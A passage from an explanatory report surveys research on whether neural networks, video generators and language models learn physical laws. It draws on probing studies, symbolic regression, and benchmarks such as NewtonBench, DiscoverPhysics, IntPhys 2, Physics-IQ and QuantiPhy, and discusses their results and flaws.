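Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more from its original training than it did. Internò and colleagues trained several networks on simulated supernovae, and all of them predicted the next state badly. A linear probe on the best frozen network estimated the total internal energy with an average error of 140 percent, and full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent. The ability to estimate energy must therefore have come largely from the fine-tuning.

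This is a serious criticism of the method, but it doesn't establish that the orbit network had learned Newton's law. The probe's force readings were still wrong by about 25 percent on average. Symbolic regression on them found a 1/r² term plus a remainder that varied with distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the mass. These results fit the blurred map of space that the Stanford team found, which would allow only a rough estimate of the force.

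Internò and colleagues also partly blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. That description fits the solar-system test but not the test that produced the five formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues report drawing stars from the full range of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

The two groups also measure different things. A linear probe shows that someone who knows what to look for, and has the true forces to fit the probe, can extract the force from the network. It doesn't show that the network uses this information. Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning because that is how people adapt networks to new tasks. A student who understood gravity wouldn't lose the concept of distance after seeing a few worked examples of force. The orbit network probably contains rough information about the force but doesn't rely on it when learning something new, which would make both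 groups right.

### Rolling balls and shaken lamps

The same design works with video, where the network has to predict pixels instead of coordinates. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) simulated coloured balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. They trained video generators on up to 3 million clips, then had them continue new clips from three frames.

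The largest generator tested in all three scenarios had an average speed error of 0.012 for a ball rolling at a speed within the training range. The measuring tool alone had an error of 0.010 on perfect videos, so the generator had almost no room to improve. For sizes and speeds outside the training range, its error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A smaller generator's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

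The errors tended to make the clip more like something in the training data. When the training data contained only slow and fast balls, with a wide gap between them, a ball of medium speed tended to speed up or slow down. When the training data contained only fast balls, moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes turned round. After training on balls of one colour and squares of another, a generator changed a new object's shape to the one paired with its colour in training, in all 1,400 test cases. Comparing such pairs of features gave an order of priority, with colour first, then size, velocity and shape.

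The generators did better when a test case fell between training cases or combined parts of them. In a more complex simulation, Kang's group trained a generator on clips of some sets of four objects and tested it on other sets. When they increased the number of object sets used in training from 6 to 60, and the number of clips tenfold, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67 to 10 percent.

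Success within the training range can also hide errors. Nishi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling*, trained a network to plan paths through a maze. Its individual paths looked reasonable, but they were longer on average than the paths it had learned from. A small detour barely affects the training error but nearly always adds distance, so the excess doesn't average out. They found similar shifts in other physical quantities, which checking one trajectory at a time would miss.

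Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone does not uncover physical laws, but later work on video complicates this. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites a second evaluation that found the same failure to extrapolate, but also reports that a video generator's internal activations can indicate whether a scene is physically plausible even when the generated video breaks physical laws. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) finds that linear probes can read speed, direction, momentum and gravity from the activations of three open-weight video generators. Adjusting the activations along the directions the probes found also changed the motion in the generated videos, so the generators make some use of this information, though not enough to make their videos physically consistent.

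The clearest positive result so far comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers adapted six broadly trained video generators to 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators received the ceiling's movement as input, and the training scored them only on the resulting video. Before this training, none could produce a normal swing.

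The hardest of their tests concerns how the period of a pendulum depends on the size of its swing. For a swing of θ₀ radians,

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period for very small swings. A swing of 60 degrees takes about 7 percent longer than one of 10 degrees. This effect is easy to miss in the training clips, where the nonlinear terms account for only 0.74 percent of the swing's squared displacement. Li and colleagues released the lamp from different angles with the ceiling still. Five of the six generators reproduced the longer period if they first saw two seconds of correct motion.

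When the generators had only a single frame, just one reproduced the longer period, in three of four runs. Another, Hunyuan, left the lamp motionless at 60 degrees, although it swung the lamp correctly when given the two-second clip. Its problem was working out the lamp's state from one picture, so the frozen lamp doesn't show that Hunyuan hadn't learned about gravity. The same problem doesn't explain the failures with rolling balls, because three frames are enough to show a ball's speed.

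The generators' broad earlier training may explain the difference between the two studies, since Kang's group trained theirs from scratch, but the tasks and inputs also differed. A lamp on a rod has far fewer ways to move than a set of colliding objects, and the tests of new lamp lengths (0.70 to 1.76 metres) went only a little beyond the training range (0.81 to 1.51 metres). Still, the lamp study shows that a network can learn a subtle physical regularity from video without anyone building the equation into its training, at least in a narrow setting.

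### From small networks to general models

The orbit network's forecasts were nearly perfect, but its force predictions were useless. Accurate forecasts therefore don't prove that a network will apply the underlying law to a new task. The orbit network was small, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so the same caution applies to larger networks.

Language models may not fail in the same way, since they have also read explanations of the law. Written problems test much more directly whether they can apply it, and the best agents now solve most of those problems. The controlled experiments are more relevant to systems that learn mainly from recorded motion, such as video generators, and to whether a network can find an unknown law just by predicting data.

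Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the other 440 values. The prompt called the values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Across five solar systems, most predictions were poor.

Anyone who thinks of gravity can calculate the missing outcome quickly. In the example prompt, one known outcome is 0.0000291 at the position (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun is 728.3, and multiplying it by the outcome gives a constant of about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing outcome is 0.0212/656.5, or 0.0000323. The same constant works for every other position in that system.

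The models had almost certainly read about the inverse-square law, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. The test can't show whether they failed to recognise that the law applied, or recognised it and then made mistakes while writing out hundreds of numbers. An agent that can run code would have little trouble with the arithmetic, but it would still have to guess that a column labelled "Outcome" contained gravitational forces.

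## Experiments in which an AI must find the law itself

Vafa's group trained a network to predict orbits and then looked for a law inside it. Other researchers give a system measurements, or a simulated laboratory, and ask it to return the law as a formula. For decades, they used programs built for this purpose. Language models can now attempt the task too, but their training data includes physics textbooks, so researchers usually test them in simulated universes with invented laws.

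### Searching for a formula

Suppose someone measures the force between two bodies at three distances and gets the first two columns of this table.

| Distance r | Measured force | 8/r | 8/r² | 8/r^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A symbolic regression program tries simple formulas, adjusts their constants and keeps the ones with small errors. Many programs then make new formulas from those, for example by changing an exponent or replacing a plus sign with a times sign. In this case, 8/r is too large at a distance of 4 and 8/r² is too small, but an exponent of 1.5 fits every row.

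A curve of the form a + br + cr² also fits the three data points, because such a curve can pass through any three points. At a distance of 16 it predicts a force of about 22, while 8/r^1.5 gives 0.125. The program must therefore also favor simple formulas. In *AI Feynman 2.0*, Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) look for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. They report that their method typically copes with noise and bad data orders of magnitude better than earlier ones.

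The number of candidate formulas grows very quickly with length. With three variables and the four operations of arithmetic, there are 36 ways to write a formula that has two slots for variables, about 870,000 with five slots and 46 billion with eight (many of them the same formula written differently). *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) introduced the original program, which reduces the search by first fitting a neural network to the data and using it to look for simplifying properties. For example, if doubling one mass doubles the force at every distance, that mass is a separate factor, and the program can divide it out to get a smaller problem. Splitting an eight-slot formula into two four-slot ones cuts 46 billion candidates to about 52,000.

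AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. Earlier publicly available software had recovered 71. On a harder set of physics formulas, AI Feynman raised the success rate from 15 to 90 percent.

Ten years earlier, Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, had worked on a different problem, in which the data have no output column. They recorded the motion of systems such as a mass on a spring and a double pendulum, and their program searched for quantities that stay constant, such as energy. Trivial expressions, such as the number 7, also stay constant, so to rule them out the program checked how the measured quantities change relative to one another.

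Take a mass on a spring, in units where its acceleration is −x, and suppose it is at x = 3 with speed v = 4. A hundredth of a second later, x has risen by about 0.04 and v has fallen by about 0.03, so the ratio of the changes is −4/3. If x² + v² is constant, small changes must satisfy

2x dx + 2v dv = 0, so dx/dv = −v/x = −4/3

which matches. The candidate x² + 2v² would require −8/3, and the number 7 predicts no ratio at all, so both fail. But (x² + v²)² passes as easily as x² + v², and again only simplicity separates them.

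Schmidt and Lipson presented this test as free of assumptions about physical laws. Hillar and Sommer (2012) disputed that in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, which *Science* had rejected. At the very least, someone who searches for a constant quantity has already guessed that the system has one, an idea that physicists took a long time to reach.

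Tailin Wu and Max Tegmark's *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (2018) describes an "AI Physicist" for simulated worlds where different laws hold in different places. The AI learned several simple theories, each for its own region, instead of one model for everything. In his thesis, *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020), Wu hoped that such ideas might one day help people discover entirely new physical theories.

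All these programs relied on people to decide what to measure. If the person who made the table had written down the coordinates of the two bodies instead of the distance between them, the same law would be

force = 8/[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]^0.75

which has four variables in place of one and is much harder to find. If the notebook also lists the room temperature, the program has to discover that it doesn't matter. And if the bodies carry electric charges that nobody wrote down, no search through the columns will find the law.

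The orbit of Mars around the Sun is an ellipse with a one-line formula, but a formula for the planet's position as seen from the Earth must also include the Earth's motion, which makes Mars periodically appear to stop and move backwards. AI Feynman, with physical assumptions built in, has recovered the equation for the orbit of Mars from Kepler's tables. But *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025), a study of the Moon's orbit, concludes that symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, and above all to choose the coordinates.

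### NewtonBench

A language model that returns F = Gm₁m₂/r² may have remembered it. LLM-SRBench, an early attempt to avoid this, uses 111 known laws rewritten in unfamiliar forms and 128 synthetic equations. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, object that a model can still recall the original law behind a rewritten one, and that the synthetic equations correspond to nothing in nature. In both sets, the model also works from a fixed table of data and can't collect more.

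Zheng and colleagues started with 12 real laws, including gravitation, Snell's law of refraction and radioactive decay, and changed exponents or operations to produce 108 new ones. Easy laws are one or two changes away from the original, medium laws add one or two more, and hard laws add another one or two. The researchers also changed the units of the constant to keep each equation dimensionally consistent.

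In the simplest version of a gravitation task, the agent chooses two masses and a distance, and the simulator returns the force. The agent can find the exponent on distance by doubling the distance and comparing the forces. If the force falls to 1/2.83 of what it was, the exponent is 1.5, because 2^1.5 is about 2.83. The rest of the formula may also differ from Newton's. For example, if the law contained m₁ + m₂ instead of m₁m₂, doubling one mass would no longer double the force.

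Two harder versions hide the same law inside a larger system, such as an orbital experiment. The agent must infer the force from what it can observe, using the equations for the rest of the system, which the prompt supplies. Each law has three versions, for a total of 324 tasks. An answer counts as correct if it has the same form as the hidden law, even if its constants differ. An AI judge marks the answers, and it agreed with human experts 98.3 percent of the time.

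The researchers tested 11 models, with four runs each. The table gives the percentage of laws that each of five of these models got right without a code interpreter.

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 72.9 | 40.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 69.4 | 62.5 | 16.7 | 65.4 |
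| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 60.4 | 50.0 | 4.9 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.2 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 2.8 | 43.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.8 |

None of the three models that answer without reasoning at length, including GPT-4.1, reached 10 percent overall. The score of GPT-5, the strongest model tested, fell by only 3 points when just the formula was made harder, by 17 when an easy formula was placed in a complex system, and by 50 when both changes were made. Its main difficulty was isolating the law from everything else that affected the measurements.

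Access to a code interpreter helped the weak models and hurt some of the strong ones. GPT-4.1's score rose from 5.8 to 18.9 percent, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50.6 to 40.9. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points, little more than the variation between runs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 used code largely for arithmetic, whereas GPT-5-mini used it mostly to fit functions. They suspect that a strong model finds a formula that fits fairly well, refines its constants and stops looking for a better one. As evidence, they report that words such as "alternatively" became rarer in Gemini's reasoning once it had code, though they acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

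Noise had a surprisingly large effect on GPT-5-mini, the only model tested with it. The smallest noise level, 0.0001, reduced accuracy by 12 to 16 percent. If that means an error of about one part in ten thousand, the data were still easily precise enough to identify the law. Doubling the distance would give a ratio of roughly 2.83 for one law and 4 for Newton's, and an error in the fourth digit can't hide that difference. The weakness must then lie in how the model handles numbers that don't come out exactly. At higher noise levels it found the right form even less often, although its formulas still predicted the numbers fairly accurately.

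Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, ran three newer but small or inexpensive models on NewtonBench. With a basic agent loop, Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer found 66.5 percent of the laws, about as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro had a year earlier. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 46.6 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash found 37.7 percent. On hard laws in complex systems, none found more than 13 percent. These results don't show how the best models of late 2026 would do, since GPT-5 had already scored higher in 2025.

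Yu and colleagues also examined how Flash-Lite went wrong. In 25 percent of its runs it made claims that its data didn't support, and in 16 percent it kept a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. They then gave the models a structured record of hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each one, and made them review it before submitting an answer. With the record, Flash-Lite kept a hypothesis despite recognised counter-evidence in 9.5 percent of runs, and its accuracy rose to 60.9 percent. The share of runs in which it considered too narrow a range of hypotheses fell only slightly, from 16.9 to 14.8 percent. Keeping such a record seems to help an agent judge its hypotheses more than it helps the agent think of new ones.

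### When nobody names the variables

A NewtonBench agent is told that the answer involves two masses and a distance. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses the benchmark alongside problems in chemistry and biology, describes NewtonBench as a setting in which the relevant variables are already known. The same is largely true of two other simulated laboratories. PhysGym varies how much background the model gets on its 97 problems, so researchers can separate what the model works out from its prior knowledge. In *Gravity-Bench-v1*, the agent studies orbiting bodies, some of which obey altered physics, and must decide when to make a limited number of observations.

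*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removes this help by using 22 worlds with much stranger physics. Some have forces that switch direction over time or fade unusually fast with distance, and others have extra dimensions or invisible particles. The agent chooses the starting positions, velocities and charges of test particles, releases them, and receives slightly noisy tracks. Nobody tells it what kind of force is at work or whether anything is hidden. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The agent passes if the program's error is below 10 percent of the natural variation in the tracks and an AI judge gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1 on a rubric written by an expert.

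The worlds with invisible particles pose Le Verrier's problem. If a test particle curves towards seemingly empty space, there may be an unseen body there, or the law of force may be unusual. Releasing particles from several directions would help, because an unseen body at rest would bend all their paths towards the same place. Even the strongest agents consistently failed in worlds with this kind of hidden structure, and the researchers attributed most failures to too little experimentation. One agent took measurements at too few times to notice that the force was changing.

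Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them in at least one of five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 percent on a single attempt and 36 percent in at least one of five, although its predictions were more accurate. Opus's explanations kept improving with more rounds of experiments, while GPT-5.5's stopped improving after about four rounds, even as its prediction error continued to fall. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then tune its parameters. Similarly, someone can fit an ellipse to an orbit without knowing the force that produces it, which is why the explanation is marked as well as the program.

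The judge was another Claude model, so it might have been biased toward Opus. But it rated GPT-5.5's explanations above Opus's when both agents had two, four or eight rounds, so bias probably doesn't explain the result. Both agents also did better with experiments they designed than with random ones, while the open models gained little from designing their own.

Results for prediction and explanation diverged again when Yu and colleagues tried their record-keeping method on DiscoverPhysics. Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error fell to a tenth of its earlier value, and it passed twice as many worlds in three attempts, but its average explanation score fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

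An agent that expects strange physics may also report it where there is none. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a good control for this. Fourteen of its scenes each change a single law, but the control scene is a room with ordinary physics, three balls and a grey tile that does nothing. An agent that reports a new force near the tile has failed, however well its formula fits.

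### Real formulas with an invented term

Invented worlds are usually tidier than the ones researchers study. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore built their benchmark, SciLaws-Bench, from 118 problems in six sciences for which researchers have published both data and formulas. In one half of the benchmark, they add a plausible new term to a published formula, hide the result in a simulator with realistic noise, and let the agent query the simulator. For example, they might add a term for energy lost in the rock to a formula that relates ground shaking in an earthquake to distance.

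GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42 percent of these tasks, compared with an average of about 12 percent across all fourteen models. Models with adjustable reasoning ran at a medium setting and had at most 30 turns, so more reasoning or more turns might raise these figures.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the published formulas. Before showing any data, they described the input and output variables and asked each model to write down the formula. All fourteen models could do this for 11 of the problems, and none could for 46. On the 11 familiar problems, the models later recovered at least the published part of the hidden law 92 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent on the 46 unfamiliar ones. Memory clearly helped with the published part, but the models found the complete law, including its invented term, about equally often in both groups.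 On the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light dims as it passes through a material, all fourteen models recovered the textbook formula and none found the invented term.

The most important exception is GPT-6, which found the full law in 39 percent of the problems whose published formula no model could recall, almost as high as its overall rate. This result is hard to explain by memory and is good evidence that a current model can find some new structure by experiment.

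In the other half of SciLaws-Bench, the model gets the real data and must find the best formula it can. A score of 50 means the formula predicts unseen data as well as the best published one, and GPT-6 averaged 51. But some of the models' formulas make no physical sense. On a nuclear physics task, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. When Huang and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same problem, the better-fitting formula was also the more scientifically valid one in only 54 percent of cases (counting ties as half), compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

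Models also discard good answers. When GPT-5.4-mini chose among five of its own formulas for each problem, 60 percent of the time it passed over one that was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on at least one. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost much less by choosing badly among the formulas they tried during a run. Better selection could therefore help weaker models nearly as much as better ideas would.

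### Models that have read only old books

The agents in these simulated worlds were still trained on modern physics, including dark matter and extra dimensions, which makes such ideas easier for them to come up with. Testing whether a model could have invented relativity or quantum theory requires training one on data that doesn't mention them. Michael Hla tried this in Machina Mirabilis, a small-scale version of the Einstein Test.

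He trained his 3.29-billion-parameter model, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. According to his description of one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then trained it further on physics texts and used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to teach it to reason about contradictions. The prompts present evidence that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, including the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay, and the model has to work out why that physics fails.

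In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Faint violet light can free electrons from sodium, but ordinary red light can't, however bright it is. If light were only a wave, a brighter beam should give each electron more energy. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light delivers its energy in packets, so that

maximum energy of an electron = hf − W

where f is the frequency of the light, h is Planck's constant and W is the energy an electron needs to escape. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1 and a packet of red light about 1.8, which explains why only the violet works.

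To pass fully, the model would have to propose the packets and derive this formula or an equivalent. Hla gives this version a physics evaluation score of 0.58 and notes that a later version did best. The score measures reasoning about the contradictions, so it's useful for comparing versions of GPT-1900 but isn't evidence that the model invented quantum theory.

Several other groups have trained models on historical text, for various purposes.

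| Model | Text from before | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 22 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.29 | 40 |
| History LLMs | 1913 | 4 | 80 |
| talkie | 1931 | 13 | 260 |

Hla also made *GPT-1905*, whose training text covers some of the physics from just before Einstein's papers, such as Lorentz's theory of the electron. The figures in the third row come from AI Paper Delta's *History LLMs*, a summary of that project, and those in the last row come from *Introducing talkie*, the announcement by talkie's makers. A still smaller model, Mr. Chatterbox, was trained on 2.93 billion tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

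Willison also quotes the talkie team saying they are interested in Hassabis's question about general relativity. The released talkie model can't be used to answer it, because its training text extends well past 1915. The model could be given a similar test on something later, such as nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938.

If GPT-1900 fails to invent relativity, its small size is the most obvious explanation. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Hla used. Nobody can write more nineteenth-century text, and most of what survives is newspapers and general books, with little physics. Developers often make up for a shortage of data by having a larger model generate more, but text from a modern model would contain modern ideas.

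Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge easily gets into the training data. A Victorian book may have a twentieth-century preface, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. Hla says in his notes on another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, that his standard 22-billion-token model "includes some post-1900 data". The version that scored 0.58 apparently began from that model. He has since trained a stricter one and filtered its physics texts for anachronisms.

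The prompts also leak information. In the Einstein Test, the testers try not to reveal which facts later turned out to matter, but GPT-1900 is given exactly those facts and told that they contradict the physics it knows. Reinforcement learning can add to the problem. If the grader knows about photons, answers that resemble descriptions of photons may earn higher rewards, and the model will learn to give them without understanding why.

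As a simple control, testers could give GPT-1900 problems that a student in 1899 could solve before asking it to replace the physics of its day. For example, they could ask it to calculate the length of the year on a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth. If it can't solve such problems, we can't infer from its failure to find relativity whether a larger language model could.

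## Tests of physical prediction from images and video

People expect a ball to bounce off a brick long before they can write an equation for it. Researchers test AI systems for such expectations in two ways. They can show a system a possible event and an impossible one, and check whether the impossible one departs further from the system's predictions. Or they can have a system continue a filmed scene or measure something in it, and compare the output with what happened.

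### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists developed the method of comparing possible and impossible events to study infants, who can't answer questions but tend to look longer at things they didn't expect. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to test AI systems on realistic computer-generated videos of about ten seconds. The videos test whether a system expects objects to keep existing when out of sight, keep their shape, move along unbroken paths and not pass through each other.

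Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either continues straight or changes course. The change of course is possible only with the brick, and the straight path only without it. A system that always rates straight paths as more likely would judge the two videos without the brick correctly and the other two incorrectly, so it would score 50 percent, the same as guessing.

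*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) measures surprise in V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA converts the video into an abstract representation and predicts the missing part of that representation rather than the missing pixels. The representation is a set of numbers that can leave out unpredictable details, such as the flutter of individual leaves. The trained network predicts the representation of the next few frames, and the researchers measure surprise as the distance between this prediction and the representation of the actual frames. V-JEPA passes a comparison if the distance is larger for the impossible video than for the possible one.

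V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98 percent of the time on the original IntPhys test, and 66 and 62 percent on two other test sets. A network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only about a week of video still beat chance on IntPhys. V-JEPA reliably detected when objects vanished, but showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions or on objects passing through each other. Garrido and colleagues suspect that it processes too few frames per second to follow such events.

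The original IntPhys has very simple scenes. IntPhys 2 adds realistic backgrounds, moving cameras and longer periods when the object is hidden. On this version, V-JEPA loses almost all of its advantage.

| System | Original IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
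| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | not reported | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | not reported | 96.4 | 92.4 |

The human figures come from majority votes of three people who rated how plausible each video was. For the main set, Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result, which inflates the models' scores.

IntPhys 2 is close to the elementary test whose failure should greatly lower our confidence that a system is generally capable. But a system can fail it for reasons other than physics. The test requires remembering an object that has been out of sight for some time, and some of the networks can process only 16 frames at once. If those frames don't include the ball, the network has no basis for predicting that it will reappear. The language models also received a limited number of frames. All the systems date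 from 2025 or earlier, so these scores may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

### Continuing a real scene

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp et al., 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 filmed experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so only the dominoes on one side of it should fall. A video generator receives the first three seconds of a clip, usually with a written description, and has to produce the next five. If it can't take video as input, it receives the last frame of those three seconds in place of the video.

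The Physics-IQ score depends mainly on whether movement occurs in the right places. If the real movement crosses 100 small patches of the picture and the generated movement crosses 80, with 60 patches in common, they cover 120 patches in total and the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. The researchers filmed every experiment twice, and the two real takes overlap by 0.678 on average. An overlap of 0.5 is therefore about 74 percent of that. Two other measures also account for when and how much things move, and the score includes a penalty for pixel errors. A generator scores 100 if its videos match the first take as well as the second take does. Physics-IQ uses the second take in place of a human baseline because people can't produce videos of what they imagine.

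The best system in January 2025, a version of Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, although its videos looked the most convincing. To measure realism, Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated videos and asked it to pick out the generated one. Gemini was right 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 86.9 percent of the time for a version of Google's Lumiere.

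Across the eight systems, realism and physical correctness were not significantly correlated. They may still be related, because with only eight systems a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to reach significance. The study better supports a weaker claim, that a video can look real and still be physically wrong. When a burning match entered a glass of water, for example, Runway's Gen 3 made a candle appear out of nowhere and had the match light it. Sora scored low partly because it often cut to a new camera shot, which makes a pixel comparison invalid whether or not the objects obey physics.

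In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) later found more problems of this kind. Of the 198 clips that generators have to continue, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions. One described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate the ball's speed, and a generator that made the ball stop short lost marks. Fifty-nine clips, including 20 of those 69, contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The team rewrote the descriptions, removed the stray movement and changed the scoring so that every clip counts equally.

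On the revised test, xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored highest of six generators, with 34.8 out of 100, and Sora 2 scored 26.5. Such scores can be unstable. With the original test's descriptions, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026. It is unlikely to have lost most of its ability to predict physical events between October and December. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the fall, but their clearer descriptions doubled the April score to 25.3, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement.

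Scores also depend on how much video the model is given. A single frame may have several physically correct continuations, but only one matches the film. The generator MAGI-1 scored about 30 when given a single frame and about 55 when given three seconds of video, according to Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*.

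Yuan's team then raised MAGI-1's score to 62.6, the highest on the original scale as of June 2026, without retraining it. They generated 16 candidate videos for each scene, steered them towards lower surprise as measured by V-JEPA 2, and kept the one with the lowest. Sora 2's score rose from 42.3 to 46.4 with selection alone. Letting a language model choose among Sora 2's candidates instead made almost no difference or lowered the score. A generator can therefore sometimes produce a more accurate video than the one it would normally return.

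*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 video generators a starting image and a question, such as what happens if someone quickly pulls away a tablecloth. Some cases test physics, while others involve social behaviour, logic puzzles or the next date on a calendar. An AI model answers several questions about each generated video, and another step compares its answers with a key. The overall score combines the share of correct answers with a separate measure for questions about sequence and cause.

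ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 scored 39.8 out of 100, Google's Veo 3.1-Fast 35.3 and Sora 2 34.3, while the six open-source generators scored between 14.4 and 17.9. This ranking closely matches one based on trained annotators' preferences, so the automatic scoring seems reasonable for comparing generators, but it is a weaker measure of how much physics they have learned. Veo scored 55.0 on world knowledge, the category with most of the everyday physics, but lower scores in the other three categories brought its overall score down to 35.3.

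Wu and colleagues also told the generators how the scene should change. This raised Sora 2's share of correct answers from 35.1 to 45.4 percent. It still got more than half wrong even though it didn't have to work out what would happen, so much of its difficulty must lie in carrying out instructions.

The answer key may also contain errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and answers, and people checked only a random sample. The paper's introduction counts a straight path as a mistake for an apple dropped from a branch, but an apple released from rest in still air does fall in a straight line.

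### From pixels to metres per second

*QuantiPhy* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Stanford University, requires models to produce numbers instead of videos. A model is given a short clip and one true value, such as an object's length, speed or acceleration, and must estimate another. The benchmark has 569 videos and 3,355 questions.

Suppose that a car crosses the picture from left to right in front of a fixed camera. It is 80 pixels long, moves 6 pixels per frame, and the camera records 30 frames per second. The question states that the car is 4 metres long, so each pixel corresponds to 4/80, or 0.05, metres. (This holds only at the car's distance from the camera, and for objects that move closer or farther away the benchmark supplies extra information about depth.) The speed is

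0.05 metres per pixel × 6 pixels per frame × 30 frames per second = 9 metres per second

A model could do well on this question without watching the clip. Cars in a city often travel at around 10 metres per second, and a model that guessed this speed would be only 11 percent too high. QuantiPhy gives partial credit by checking an answer against ten tolerances, from 90 percent down to 5 percent. The guess falls within eight of them, so it would earn 80 points out of 100.

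Now suppose the same clip shows a toy car 0.2 metres long. Each pixel corresponds to 0.0025 metres, and the speed is 0.45 metres per second. A model that answers 10 because cars usually drive at that speed, or 9 because cars are usually 4 metres long, is too high by a factor of 20 or more and scores zero.

Human participants averaged 55.6 points on QuantiPhy. ChatGPT-5.1 came closest with 53.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 22.8. The human average is a low standard because people estimate by eye. A program with the exact position of every pixel could answer almost perfectly.

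Li and colleagues changed 161 of the questions to find out where the models' answers came from. In one version they removed the video. In another they kept it but multiplied the given value by a factor between 0.001 and 700, so the right answer changed by the same factor. They also led the models through the calculation one step at a time.

| Model | Normal question | No video | Altered value | Guided steps |
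|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 56.1 | 39.0 | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.9 | 46.1 | 29.9 | 49.8 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 34.2 | 50.8 | 29.6 | 53.7 |
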